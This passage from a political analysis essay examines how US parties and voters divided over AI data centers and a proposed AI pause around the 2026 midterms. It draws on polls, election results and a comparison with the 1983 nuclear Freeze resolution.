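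Politicians have divided less clearly along party lines over data centers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that several potential Democratic candidates were reluctant to support a moratorium on new data centers. But Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause." Both were referring to construction rather than the development of more capable AI, but their positions show that Republicans can oppose part of the industry without leaving Trump's party.

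The November elections probably strengthened the link between Democrats and opposition to the industry. Democrats won control of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard lines on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Politicians in both parties may conclude that opposing data centers is a Democratic position, even though local measures against data centers passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot.

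### Has concern moved votes or laws?

Exit polls found large majorities opposed to building data centers nearby (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reads the Democratic victory as a vote against them. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that only 1 percent of voters in a postelection survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

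*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports similar results from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. AI came last among 13 issues they cared about, although half thought it was moving too fast. An organization founded by Alex Bores, who supports AI safety laws, commissioned the poll, so the organization had no reason to make AI look unimportant.

These surveys may understate AI's influence, because a voter worried about power bills or jobs could name the economy instead. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same Newsweek event as Buchanan that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Researchers could learn more by comparing the swing to Democrats in counties with a proposed data center to the swing in similar counties without one. A national swing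 should affect both, so a larger swing near the sites would suggest that data centers influenced votes.

The clearest effect on federal law so far is a defeat for the industry. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Republican voters opposed the ban by 50 percent to 31, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Public opinion was only part of the reason, since state officials and children's groups had also lobbied against it. Blocking a proposal is easier than passing one, and Congress has passed no law to slow frontier AI.

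The new Democratic majority could give a pause bill the kind of vote the Freeze got in 1983. Members can act on an issue without proof that it won them their seats. After the 1982 election, many concluded that voters wanted arms control, even though the election took place during a severe recession.

However, a party-line vote would help less this time. The House freeze resolution was a message to the president, so it needed only a simple majority. A pause needs a binding law, and if Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. That means 67 senators if everyone votes, far more than the Democrats will have.

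### How to tell whether sorting is spreading

The best early evidence would come from Republicans who follow politics closely, since in Zaller's account they hear their leaders first. If they became less worried about AI while other Republicans did not, the president's message would probably be influencing them. A survey could also describe the same pause to two random groups and tell only one that Sanders proposed it and Trump opposed it. A much larger party gap in the group that was told would show how quickly a national campaign could divide voters.

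The AP-NORC question on pace provides a baseline, but if about 40 percent of its sample belongs to each party, the 22-point gap would have to grow by roughly nine points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. Pollsters could also track the 39 percent who trust neither party on AI. If most of them came to trust the Democrats on it while Republicans grew less worried, concern about AI would be becoming partisan, as concern about climate change did.

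In Congress, the key measure of bipartisan concern about AI is how many Republicans sponsor an actual pause. The Freeze resolution had a Republican sponsor from the day its supporters announced it.
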